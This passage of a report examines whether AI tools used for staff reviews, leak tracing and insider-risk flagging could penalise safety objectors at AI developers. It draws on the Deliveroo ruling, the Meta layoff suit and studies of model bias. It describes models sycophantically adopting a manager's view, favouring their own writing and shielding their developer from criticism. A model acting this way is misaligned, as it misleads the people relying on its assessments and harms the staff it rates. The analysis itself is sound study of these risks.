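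A researcher who files a safety complaint could therefore expose her own messages to a search. Anthropic has a good reason to search them, since someone has to find out whether the complaint is true, and it limits access to what is relevant to the incident. But a person or model running the search could still find unguarded remarks about her managers. Anthropic keeps messages for as long as an employee works there (three months for some records of system use in France), so there may be years of them.

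Business Report lists marketing, organising data and coordinating events as uses of AI at Anthropic, but not writing or scoring reviews.

### What is not publicly known

Managers may be using AI informally, with no special tool or policy. A manager at OpenAI who already uses a model to summarise long message threads could also ask it to summarise a colleague's work over the year. The same would be easy at any company whose staff have a capable chatbot and access to each other's documents. Neither published policies nor a list of approved HR software would show this use. The privacy policies of OpenAI and Anthropic don't make clear whether it happens at either company or whether either forbids it.

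This report establishes even less about xAI. According to Angelo, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, asked staff at his social network X in 2022 to explain what they had accomplished each week, but this does not show how xAI uses AI to manage people.

The reports on Meta also do not show how safety staff fared under the AI-use criterion. Checkpoint has two review cycles a year, so Meta could compare the grades of safety staff with those of other employees before and after it dropped the criterion in September 2026. A narrower gap afterwards would suggest that the criterion had counted against safety work. However, the September memo changed several criteria at once, so even Meta might struggle to separate their effects.

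## Two legal disputes over scores that ignored the reason for absence

A low output score can mean that someone worked badly or that she was away. In December 2020 an Italian judge ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against its riders, because its ranking counted a strike as an ordinary missed shift. The 26 Meta employees who sued over the company's 2026 layoffs make a similar claim about medical and family leave. They have proved much less, and Meta denies that AI chose anyone. Neither dispute involved safety dissent, but a researcher who stops her usual work to test a model can get a similarly low output score to someone who was away.

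### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Every Monday, Deliveroo's Italian riders could book work sessions for the following week. The calendar opened at 11 a.m. for the 15 percent of riders with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. for the next 25 percent and at 5 p.m. for everyone else, so each group could book only the sessions that earlier groups had left. These details come from the full text of the ruling, the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), which Judge Chiara Zompì signed on December 31, 2020.

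Two indices decided a rider's group. The reliability index fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first fifteen minutes. The other index counted how often the rider was available at peak times, between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. The app also checked location, so riders could log in only from the zone they had booked. A rider who booked a Saturday evening session and stayed at home therefore lost reliability, and probably peak participation too, whether the reason was a strike, a fever or forgetting.

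A rider could lose most of the week's work after a small drop in score. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said that riders in the first group could book up to 40 hours, those in the second between 13 and 17, and those in the third one or two. After he cancelled some weekend sessions at short notice, his reliability fell from 86 to 81 percent, his peak index also fell, and he dropped from the second group to the third. The hours are one rider's estimates, but Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that the first group had more sessions to choose from.

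Nothing in the ruling suggests that the ranking used machine learning. Some commentators call the ranking "Frank", as in the title of Purificato's article below, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program that assigned orders and had nothing to do with riders' statistics.

### Why the judge found discrimination

Three local unions brought the case in December 2019. Deliveroo argued that booking was optional because riders could also log in whenever a session had room. Zompì answered that offering another way to get work did not fix the flaw in the booking system, and that advance bookings could fill most sessions. Prisco said he had never found a session with room.

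Deliveroo also argued that a rider who was ill or wanted to stop work could log in and then deliver nothing. But he would have had to travel to his zone to log in, and Zompì considered this incompatible with a strike, which means staying away from work altogether. Strikers also could not be expected to protect their scores by cancelling a day ahead, because the company would then have replaced them and the strike would have had no effect.

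Deliveroo maintained that because its riders were self-employed, it did not know or want to know why they missed a session. Zompì held that Italian law protects platform couriers from discrimination whatever their contracts call them. She found the system potentially discriminatory because it treated a rider who skipped a session on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone meant it to.

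Madelli's testimony further damaged the company's defence. He said that Deliveroo corrected a rider's statistics only when an accident stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts or when the site crashed. In those cases, a special program simulated attendance at the missed session. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo could correct the scores when it wanted to and had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes or illness.

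Zompì found discrimination in how Deliveroo chose to treat absences, but she did not find that the company had set out to punish strikers. The unions had pointed out that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the riders' first strikes, in 2017 and 2018. Zompì drew no conclusion from the timing and expressly classed the discrimination as indirect.

Under Italian law, the unions needed only to present facts from which a court could presume discrimination, and did not have to name any rider who had lost work. Deliveroo then had to justify its system. It never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics, which counted against it when the two sides disagreed over late cancellations. A union official, Silvia Simoncini, testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay. But nobody measured how many strikers had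 fallen to a lower group or how many hours they had lost. *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) therefore describes the ruling as declaring the booking system "potentially discriminatory".

Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking on November 2, 2020, and asked the judge to end the case for that reason. She refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. She ordered the company to publish the ruling on its website and in the platform's FAQ, to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay €50,000 in damages plus legal costs. The damages went to the unions rather than to individual riders, for harm to the collective interest the unions represent. According to *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), an article in a labour-law journal, this was probably the first European court decision on discrimination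 by algorithm.

### What the Meta employees allege

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and it told the affected employees on May 20. On July 13, nine days before their employment was due to end, 26 of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, each had taken or sought protected leave or asked for an adjustment for a disability within the previous two years. Protected leave is time off, such as for an illness or a birth, that an employer may not hold against the employee.

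The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a collection of AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the inputs:

- Metamate, the chatbot that Meta also encourages staff to use for drafting reviews
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- a productivity score based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
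- dashboards of AI token use
- AI-assisted performance reviews

The plaintiffs say that Meta did not pause these systems for people on leave. According to the complaint, many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is away (quoted in Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*…). For example, an employee who makes three code changes a week will make 156 in a year without leave but 120 in a year with twelve weeks of leave. Her total is 23 percent lower, though she kept the same pace while at work. One plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell in this way because the system treated her leave as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period, according to the law firm Holland & Hart.

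The suit also contains an accusation that does not depend on software. One man says a manager discouraged him from taking medical leave by warning that it would get him selected for the layoffs. If an arbitrator accepts this, it will be evidence of the manager's intent, but it would show little about whether a scoring system lowered anyone's score during leave.

The plaintiffs cannot show from their number alone that Meta disproportionately selected people who had taken leave. If, for example, 15 percent of Meta's staff had taken protected leave in the previous two years, a selection that ignored leave would still have included about 1,200 such people among the 8,000. To show a pattern, the plaintiffs would need to compare the rate at which Meta selected people who had taken leave with the rate for similar colleagues who had not, and only Meta has those figures.

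### Meta's answer

Meta says that people made the decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss using seven criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She added that AI made none of the selections and that nobody lost their job because of leave or disability. Meta also denied basing dismissals or performance reviews on AI usage, according to Wiessner's July 2026 Reuters article, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*….

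If all of this is true, the plaintiffs' main theory is wrong. But a person can make a decision using a number that software produced, and Doan's statement about who decided does not rule that out. Past performance ratings are the obvious example. A business leader who never opened Metamate could have sorted a team by rating when some of the ratings were based on reviews that Metamate had helped write, or on a year's output with three months missing. Deliveroo's fifteen-minute rule was also neutral, but it ignored the reason for a rider's absence.

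The denial about performance reviews is harder to reconcile with the "AI-driven impact" criterion that Meta had announced for 2026. Meta may mean that it judged what people achieved with AI, not how much they used it. The timing also supports Meta somewhat, because it chose whom to lay off in spring 2026, when the latest full-year ratings were presumably those for 2025, which left out individual usage figures. Token counts are therefore less likely to have influenced the layoffs than drafted reviews or output lost during leave, unless Meta consulted the dashboards separately, as the plaintiffs allege.

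It is also uncertain whether keystrokes were used as the plaintiffs allege. The plaintiffs have not yet produced public evidence that anyone turned the recordings Meta planned to use for AI training into a score, or that a manager saw such a score.

### Why the judge let the layoffs proceed

The employees had signed agreements to settle workplace disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, and they had already begun that process. They wanted the court to let them keep their jobs until the arbitration ended, and first asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure. Judge William Orrick denied that request on July 17, 2026.

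Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which their lawyers welcomed as confirmation that the core of the case was moving forward. But "serious questions" is a lower bar than a likelihood of success, which he found the plaintiffs had not shown. They could not contradict Doan's account with evidence because, as he put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports that Orrick considered himself bound to take Meta at its word for the time being. But he wrote in his order that the exchange of evidence during arbitration would be necessary "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants", according to Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*.

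The plaintiffs also had to show harm that money could not later repair. They named five kinds, and *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, published by Manatt, explains that Orrick held an arbitrator could make up for four of them, including lost health insurance and unvested equity. The exception was immigration status. Four of the plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored, and they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that this harm was probably irreparable, and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four. His ruling on unvested equity is discouraging for staff of AI developers, whose equity is often their largest stake. They may eventually recover its value, but they are unlikely to persuade a court to stop a dismissal because they would lose it.

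At an August 24 hearing on a longer-lasting order, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get one because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win. He thought arbitration was a better place for their claims and noted that they could request an independent audit of the layoffs there (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Press coverage does not make clear whether he then issued a written ruling. As of December 2026, no court or arbitrator is known to have found that AI selected any of the 26.

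The public may never learn whether it did, because arbitration is confidential and each employee's case proceeds separately. This process suits a dispute over one person's unpaid bonus much better than a claim about a scoring system, which depends on comparing many people. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees in other cases, told Wiessner that even a worker who proves that a system discriminates cannot share the proof with colleagues. Companies answer that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, told Black that he expected the Meta claims to end in confidential decisions with little value as precedent. The plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta staff to share what they know about the selection.

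### What each side could prove

In Bologna, the two sides mostly agreed on how the ranking worked. Deliveroo had described the indices in its contracts, on its website and in its court papers, and its own witness supplied the percentages. They disagreed over whether such a system was lawful. In the California suit against Meta, the first question is whether the alleged system existed in that form and played any part in the layoffs. The Bologna ruling is therefore good evidence that a score can penalise legally protected conduct by ignoring the reason for an absence. The Meta suit so far adds an allegation that something similar happened at an AI developer.

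Secrecy also had opposite effects in the two cases. Withholding its formula hurt Deliveroo because the burden of explaining had passed to the company. Meta benefited because its employees could not see how it had chosen them, so its sworn account went unchallenged. This contrast reflects timing as much as the differences between Italian and American law. Zompì had heard witnesses and was deciding the case, though in a summary procedure, while Orrick had only days to decide whether to freeze a layoff. An arbitrator who can demand the selection records may yet view Meta's evidence differently.

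### How far the comparison with safety dissent goes

Safety work is most like leave when it takes time but does not count toward the measure. The researcher who made 22 code changes to her colleagues' 40 had spent six weeks of the quarter on safety work. If her employer excluded those six weeks from the measurement period, as the Meta plaintiffs say Meta should have done for leave, she would have 22 changes in seven weeks, or about three a week, the same rate as her colleagues.

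The correction is harder to make for her than for someone on leave, because leave has a start date, an end date and an approval on file. She may have run her tests between other tasks, and her manager may think they needed two weeks, not six. If an employer excluded every week described as safety work, people would also be tempted to describe their slow weeks that way. Even a perfect correction would only treat her as absent during what may have been her most valuable work of the year.

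A refusal to work on a release is closer to the riders' strike. The employee withholds work for a reason, but a tool that counts closed tasks records only that the task is still open. Italy's constitution protects the right to strike, and US statutes protect medical and family leave, but a refusal to work on a release may have no such protection.

A strike appeared in Deliveroo's system only as a missed log-in, with no explanation. An employee who dissents in a memo or a long planning thread, by contrast, puts her reasons into the documents that a tool like Metamate searches. The model or the manager may then count those reasons against her. This makes the remedy less obvious than it was for the riders. Deliveroo needed to know why a rider was missing to avoid penalizing him, but an objector with a hostile manager may be safer if the manager sees only her results. Yet if her reasons stay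 hidden, nobody can correct her score for the six weeks.

The written record also changes what an employee can prove. A personnel department can list everyone who took leave and compare their scores with those of their colleagues. It has no such list of objectors. To make one, it would have to decide whether a sceptical comment in a meeting counts, and a vindictive manager could use the list against the people on it. But a dated memo can show that a manager knew about an objection before writing a review, which a missed log-in could not do for a strike.

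Madelli's evidence about exceptions may be the part of the Bologna case that applies best to AI developers. An investigator at an AI developer could ask which interruptions the company already allows for when it scores output. If it adjusts the figures for parental leave, a server failure or a month spent interviewing job candidates, it can also adjust them for safety testing. If it didn't, the company could no longer blame the software, though this would not prove hostility towards people who object.

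## How language models rate staff from written records

A language model that rates a researcher from her messages and memos may omit or misdescribe the reasons for her safety objections, or rate her lower for them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models rate employees lower for raising such objections. In the closest experiment, seven models compared versions of the same CV, and all seven tended to reject the version that stressed human checks on AI. The effect was much weaker when the candidates had different qualifications. Most of the related experiments used job applications or academic papers, and many used models older than those in use in December 2026.

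### Which documents the model reads

A review tool usually cannot read everything an employee wrote in a year, so it first searches for documents that seem relevant. A common method compares the meaning of the request with the meaning of each document and keeps the closest matches. Suppose the researcher produced 3,000 messages and files in a year, and the tool reads 50 of them. A search for accomplishments will easily find posts announcing a launch, but it may rank her memo arguing against a launch too low to include. A search for feedback on collaboration may find the thread where she argued with the launch team, but not the test results they were arguing about.

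This is an inference from how such searches work, and none of the experiments below measured it. A company could easily check it by having the tool list the documents it used.

### What the summary leaves out

Even if the tool finds the memo, its summary may omit the memo's argument. *ARC* (2025) tested how well models' summaries of long documents covered the main arguments. Every model missed some of them, and legal opinions were especially hard to cover fully. A summary could therefore correctly report that the researcher wrote a memo on release testing without mentioning what she found.

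A summary of colleagues' feedback can merge different views into a single sentiment and hide a strong minority view, which *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes as opinion smoothing. If four colleagues find the researcher obstructive and a fifth writes that her tests exposed the model's worst flaw, the summary might read "mixed feedback on teamwork".

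*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured a similar problem on a larger scale. It collected 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten public questions, and found that summaries by 18 models tended to under-represent minority positions. An employee who raises a safety objection is often in the minority too, but five colleagues' comments are much easier to represent than 300 strangers' opinions.

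Models were also poor at judging whether a summary represented a particular person's view. The correlation between their ratings and people's ratings was never above 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company that used one model to check another's summaries would probably miss many omissions.

Summaries can also change the slant of a text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested models that are now several generations old, and most of them changed the slant in about 15 percent of cases. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often had more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission.

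These changes don't always hurt the person described. In the first study's news interviews, models turned negative passages neutral at least as often as they turned neutral ones negative. A summary could therefore make the researcher's argument with the launch team look calmer than it was.

### The closest test to safety dissent

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether models favour job candidates who trust AI. They took 566 real CVs from 24 lines of work and had a model rewrite only the introductory paragraph of each, in four ways. One version expressed strong trust in AI, one described using AI pragmatically without taking a side, and one did not mention AI. The fourth, sceptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed verification, accountability and human oversight in polite, professional language.

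Seven models then chose between two versions of the same CV, seeing each pair in both orders. With every model, the sceptical version lost more often than it won against each of the other three. Against the version that did not mention AI, its net loss ranged from 6 percentage points with Claude 3 Haiku to 62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A net loss of 62 points means, for example, 81 losses and 19 wins in 100 comparisons.

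The models' explanations may matter more for staff reviews than their scores. The explanations often described the winning version as more "efficient" or "strategic" and treated the language about oversight as less relevant. A performance summary could similarly recast an objection, turning "insisted on a further round of tests" into "slow to adapt to launch priorities", without a hostile word in either the record or the summary.

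Telling a model to ignore attitudes to AI did not reliably help. When Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, its preference for the AI-trusting version over the one that did not mention AI almost disappeared. But the sceptical version's net loss to the one that did not mention AI rose from 13 points to 82. One possible reason is that the model then disregarded the sentences about verification, leaving less evidence of the sceptical candidate's skills. Mao and colleagues suggest that their own remedy, which scores skills separately from attitude, may have a similar problem. Language about oversight may express an opinion and also be evidence of a useful skill, so a model that disregards the opinion can miss that evidence.

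The effect was much smaller when the CVs came from different people. Mao and colleagues swapped the versions between two candidates for the same kind of job, and in many cases qualifications decided the result whichever version each candidate had. The version that did not mention AI had a net loss of at most 6 points. A penalty of this size would rarely make a strong researcher look weak, but it could matter to someone near the boundary between two grades. At Meta, an employee rated one grade below the usual one loses at least half their bonus.

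Several differences limit how far this result applies to safety dissent. The CVs expressed a general attitude, whereas the researcher opposed a particular release, perhaps of the model that is rating her, and may have used sharper words. On the other hand, the models were screening chefs and accountants as well as engineers. If the tool is told that the researcher's job is to find faults, it may count verification in her favour. The experiment makes a penalty for safety dissent more plausible, but gives no good estimate of its size.

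Mao and colleagues also simulated what might happen if such preferences shaped a company's leadership. They had GPT-4o play board members with different attitudes to AI and vote on business proposals, some with a fatal flaw. Boards that trusted AI approved 87 percent of the flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 15 percent. Both approved almost all the sound ones. Because the boards were role-played, the figures are weak evidence about real directors, but they suggest that scepticism about AI, which the screeners marked down, can be useful.

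### Cautious and confident wording

Safety objections are often heavily hedged. A careful researcher writes that a model may give meaningful help to an attacker in some of the cases she tested, while the launch lead writes that the model is ready. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such wording. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, while keeping the scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed both versions separately.

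All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The preference was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of papers, the cautious version higher for 6 percent, and the two equally for the rest. It would have accepted about 106 papers only in their confident form and 14 only in their cautious form. Its average scores were closer, at 4.6 out of 10 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a much weaker preference, scoring the confident version higher for 36 percent of papers and the cautious version higher for 27 percent.

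Part of the effect could be legitimate if hedging had weakened the papers' claims. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions the lowest marks, though those marks rose once the researchers removed the hedging words. The cautious versions were also heavily hedged, with nearly 14 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so a typical memo would probably lose less. In a further test on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores in all three, but adding emphatic words to the cautious versions did not reliably raise theirs. A researcher might therefore gain more by cutting unnecessary qualifications than by overstating her case, although some of her qualifications are the most important part of the memo.

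Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that writing resembling a non-native speaker's had little or no effect, provided it was grammatical. This is mildly reassuring for foreign staff at AI developers, who may already have more to lose from a bad review.

Smaller models can be sensitive to the layout of a document as well as its wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, such as bullet points or paragraphs. Changing the presentation altered 29 to 46 percent of comparisons between candidates, depending on which small open model was used. But about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design, and a tie that became a narrow win counted as a change.

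Rewording the model's instructions may matter less than rewording the record, as long as the instructions keep the same meaning. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), rephrasing the prompt changed the average measures of accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.07. Mao and colleagues' instruction to ignore attitudes had a far larger effect, but it changed the model's task.

### Earlier ratings and the manager's opinion

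A model that drafts a review may see last year's rating or a score from another tool. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of such a number. They had eight models repeatedly grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score below 4, which they had picked at random.

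The added information lowered the new scores from seven of the eight models. Average scores fell by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for one version of Llama. The share of texts that Claude rated acceptable fell by 22 percentage points. Neither asking a model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the information reduced the effect on scores. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the rest of the added text, which also stated how many attempts there had been.

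A real past rating contains some information about an employee, so a model should not always ignore it, but one unfair rating could lower the next. If the researcher's manager marked her down in June because of the memo, a model that sees the June rating may score her December work lower even if it never reads the memo. The effect averaged 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.32 for summaries, so someone who mostly writes reports might be affected more than someone who mostly writes code.

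The manager's stated opinion may have a similar influence. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far 18 models shifted towards the user's view on disputed claims. Among the leading models at the time, scores ranged from roughly zero for Claude Fable 5, meaning the user's view made almost no difference, to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Every model became much more compliant when the user gave it a task instead of discussing the claim. Drafting a review is a task, so a model that would dispute "she isn't a team player" in conversation might still write it into a review on request.

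Long exchanges may make this worse. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that, across 300 conversations with 13 models, the share of answers matching the user's view rose from 22 to 71 percent as the user kept arguing. The conversations were about opinions on general topics, not assessments of people. But a manager who keeps correcting a draft assessment until it sounds right is having a similar conversation, and may then mistake the result for an independent view.

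### Text that a model wrote itself

Some experiments suggest that models favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new opening summaries for 2,245 human-written CVs, then had each model choose between summaries. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. But the models saw only the summaries, without the candidates' job histories.

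The advantage looks much smaller when a model has more information about the candidate. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, ran 414,000 evaluations of 500 candidates, using cover letters written by eleven models. When the evaluator could also see the CV, the largest preference for its own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale. When it saw only CVs, it scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones. However, AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment did not test whether people who write their own are at a disadvantage.

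Some of the measured self-preference may also be an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known experiments with a control for cases where the evaluator was unsure which answer was better. This uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the apparent preference on average.

Self-preference would harm safety dissenters as a group only if they used AI less in their writing than their colleagues. A researcher who distrusts the company's model might well write her own self-review while others have Metamate draft theirs, but there is no evidence on whether dissenters do this.

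### Criticism of the model's own developer

When an AI developer rates its staff with its own model, the written records may include objections to a release, which are partly criticisms of the company that built the model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models grade how favourable the answers were. They registered their method in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

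Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favoured their own developer over others. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. At each of these four companies, the newest model was the least partial, though Finke and Casper warn that newer models may be better at recognising a test. They found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

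A model that plays down bad news about its developer might also play down a fault that a safety researcher found, which could make her discovery look minor and her persistence unreasonable. That is different from marking her down for reporting the fault. Finke and Casper found no partiality when models graded other models' answers, but the graders were not told which company's model had written each answer. A memo about a model's own release would show the model which company was involved.

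In another test, *Value Leakage* (2026) had models estimate the chance that language models will lead to human-level general AI by 2035, based on posts tagged with different companies' names. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimates whether or not the tag was OpenAI, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly lower estimates when the tag was Google. Any loyalty to a developer therefore seems to vary with the model and the question. The cause of any such partiality is unknown. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have intended it, produced it by accident through its training data, or trained a model that developed it as a goal of its own.

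### Consistency and agreement with people

Models can score consistently despite these biases. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, each evaluator scored the same application four times, and its scores typically varied by no more than half a point out of ten. Different models also ranked the candidates in nearly the same order, with an average correlation above 0.9. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found similar stability across ten runs in four of their six models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores varied by about 1.2 points.

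Language models can rank people in the same order and still give them different grades. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39 percent of CVs, partly because one model gave higher ratings than the others. An employee's grade could therefore depend on which model her manager uses. Comparing her with colleagues would be fair only if the same model rated all of them with the same instructions.

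A model can also agree with human raters about as well as they agree with one another. On the original conference papers, agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human reviewers measured 0.88, compared with 0.84 among the reviewers themselves. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier, smaller test that is closer to staff appraisal, because universities may use such scores in promotion decisions. Three models' scores for 58 articles correlated moderately with a department's own ratings, even when the models saw only the title and abstract. A score can therefore look reasonable when the model hasn't read the full article.

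Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human reviewers but also had the strongest preference for confident writing. It may have learned that preference from people. If so, having a manager rate the researcher instead would not help her. Neither Macharla Vasu and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues gave human raters the same matched texts, so their experiments cannot show whether a manager would have treated her more fairly.

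## Leak tracing and insider-risk flags

AI developers also search staff records for security reasons. OpenAI's security staff reportedly use a version of ChatGPT to work out who leaked a story to the press, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring people to find employees who spy or steal. They have good reasons to do this, but the records of an employee gathering evidence for a safety complaint can look much like those of one preparing a leak. Even a fairly accurate tool might therefore flag employees with safety complaints far more often than their colleagues. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI developer.

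### How OpenAI reportedly traces leaks

The technology news site The Information described OpenAI's tool in February 2026, relying on one person familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the tool a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs. The tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Palazzolo, in *to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, describes this as cross-referencing articles with access logs.

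It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or how this version of ChatGPT differs from others. The Decoder suggests it could be an internal AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented, which answers employees' questions using Slack messages and Google Docs. If so, OpenAI could use the same software to trace leaks and to summarise an employee's work over the year.

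A search like this narrows the list of suspects, but it may not identify the source. Suppose a newspaper reports the researcher's finding about biological weapons, and 40 people had opened her test report. She wrote it, opened it most often and sent the messages that most resemble the article, so she would rank near the top of any list ordered by connection to the story, whether or not she spoke to a journalist. The real source may have heard about the result in a meeting and never opened the file. After any story about a safety test, a search will flag the people who ran the test, who are also among the most likely to have objected to the release.

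### Why AI developers watch their own staff

On October 9, 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The recorder's contents were encrypted. The engineer was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

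The criminal complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives, and that OpenAI's security staff found a second recorder in his bag (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

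The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison, according to iFeng's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors say a Saudi military official rebooked the flights out of the United States for the engineer's family. The defense lawyer says that the official is a relative by marriage and that the engineer's wife left because of a visa problem.

If the allegations are true, an employee tried to record some of the company's most confidential discussions, and a company that ignored such a risk would be negligent. The case is weaker support for AI flags. By the Department's account, the first evidence was a device that staff found and camera footage. The engineer's questions to the workplace tool later became evidence, but there is no sign that software flagged them at the time.

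Revelio Labs, which analyses job data, counted 33 insider-risk job openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Both companies also recruit from US intelligence agencies. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the head of the intelligence firm Strider says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

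A crude insider-risk flag could single out employees who objected because they wanted better security. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised concerns internally about its security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### What leakers and objectors have in common

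Leak tracing starts with a published story and works backwards. Insider-risk tools usually run all the time and look for suspicious behaviour before anything has gone missing. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's advertisement for a senior security investigator lists experience with several of these tools. One kind gathers security logs from across the company, another watches for sensitive data leaving it, and a third looks for people whose behaviour has suddenly changed.

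*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) lists unusual file access, after-hours logins and atypical communication as typical signs of an insider threat. The researcher with the memo could show all three. During her six weeks of tests, she opens restricted files she has never needed before, works late because the launch date is fixed, and writes to people outside her team to check her results.

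Comparing employees with their own past behaviour does not solve this. Alghamdi and colleagues built a version of their detector that compares each stretch of a person's activity with similar stretches from that person's history. This should avoid flagging someone who always works at night, but it could still flag an employee who has just discovered a serious fault and has good reason to behave differently from usual.

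Objectors may also copy documents because they expect to need proof later, or they may contact a lawyer, a regulator or an outside expert. A log can record that a file left the company, but whether the employee was entitled to send it depends on its contents, the recipient and the applicable law. Other signals separate the two groups better, since an objector has little reason to look up executives' calendars and no reason to hide a microphone.

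The tone of someone's messages is a particularly poor signal. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models as detectors on 51 days of records from a simulated company. One of their targets was Tasha, a "disgruntled" employee who wrote passive-aggressive Slack messages, logged in at odd hours and read other departments' work tickets, but took no data. All ten models flagged her, which the test counted as a success, but a frustrated safety researcher could produce the same record.

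The simulation's real thief, Jax, kept his messages deliberately neutral. Two of the models detected Tasha's tone but missed the change in his, though they identified him by other means. A tool that relies heavily on tone may therefore be better at finding openly unhappy people than would-be thieves, who have good reason to stay polite.

### How many innocent people a good tool would flag

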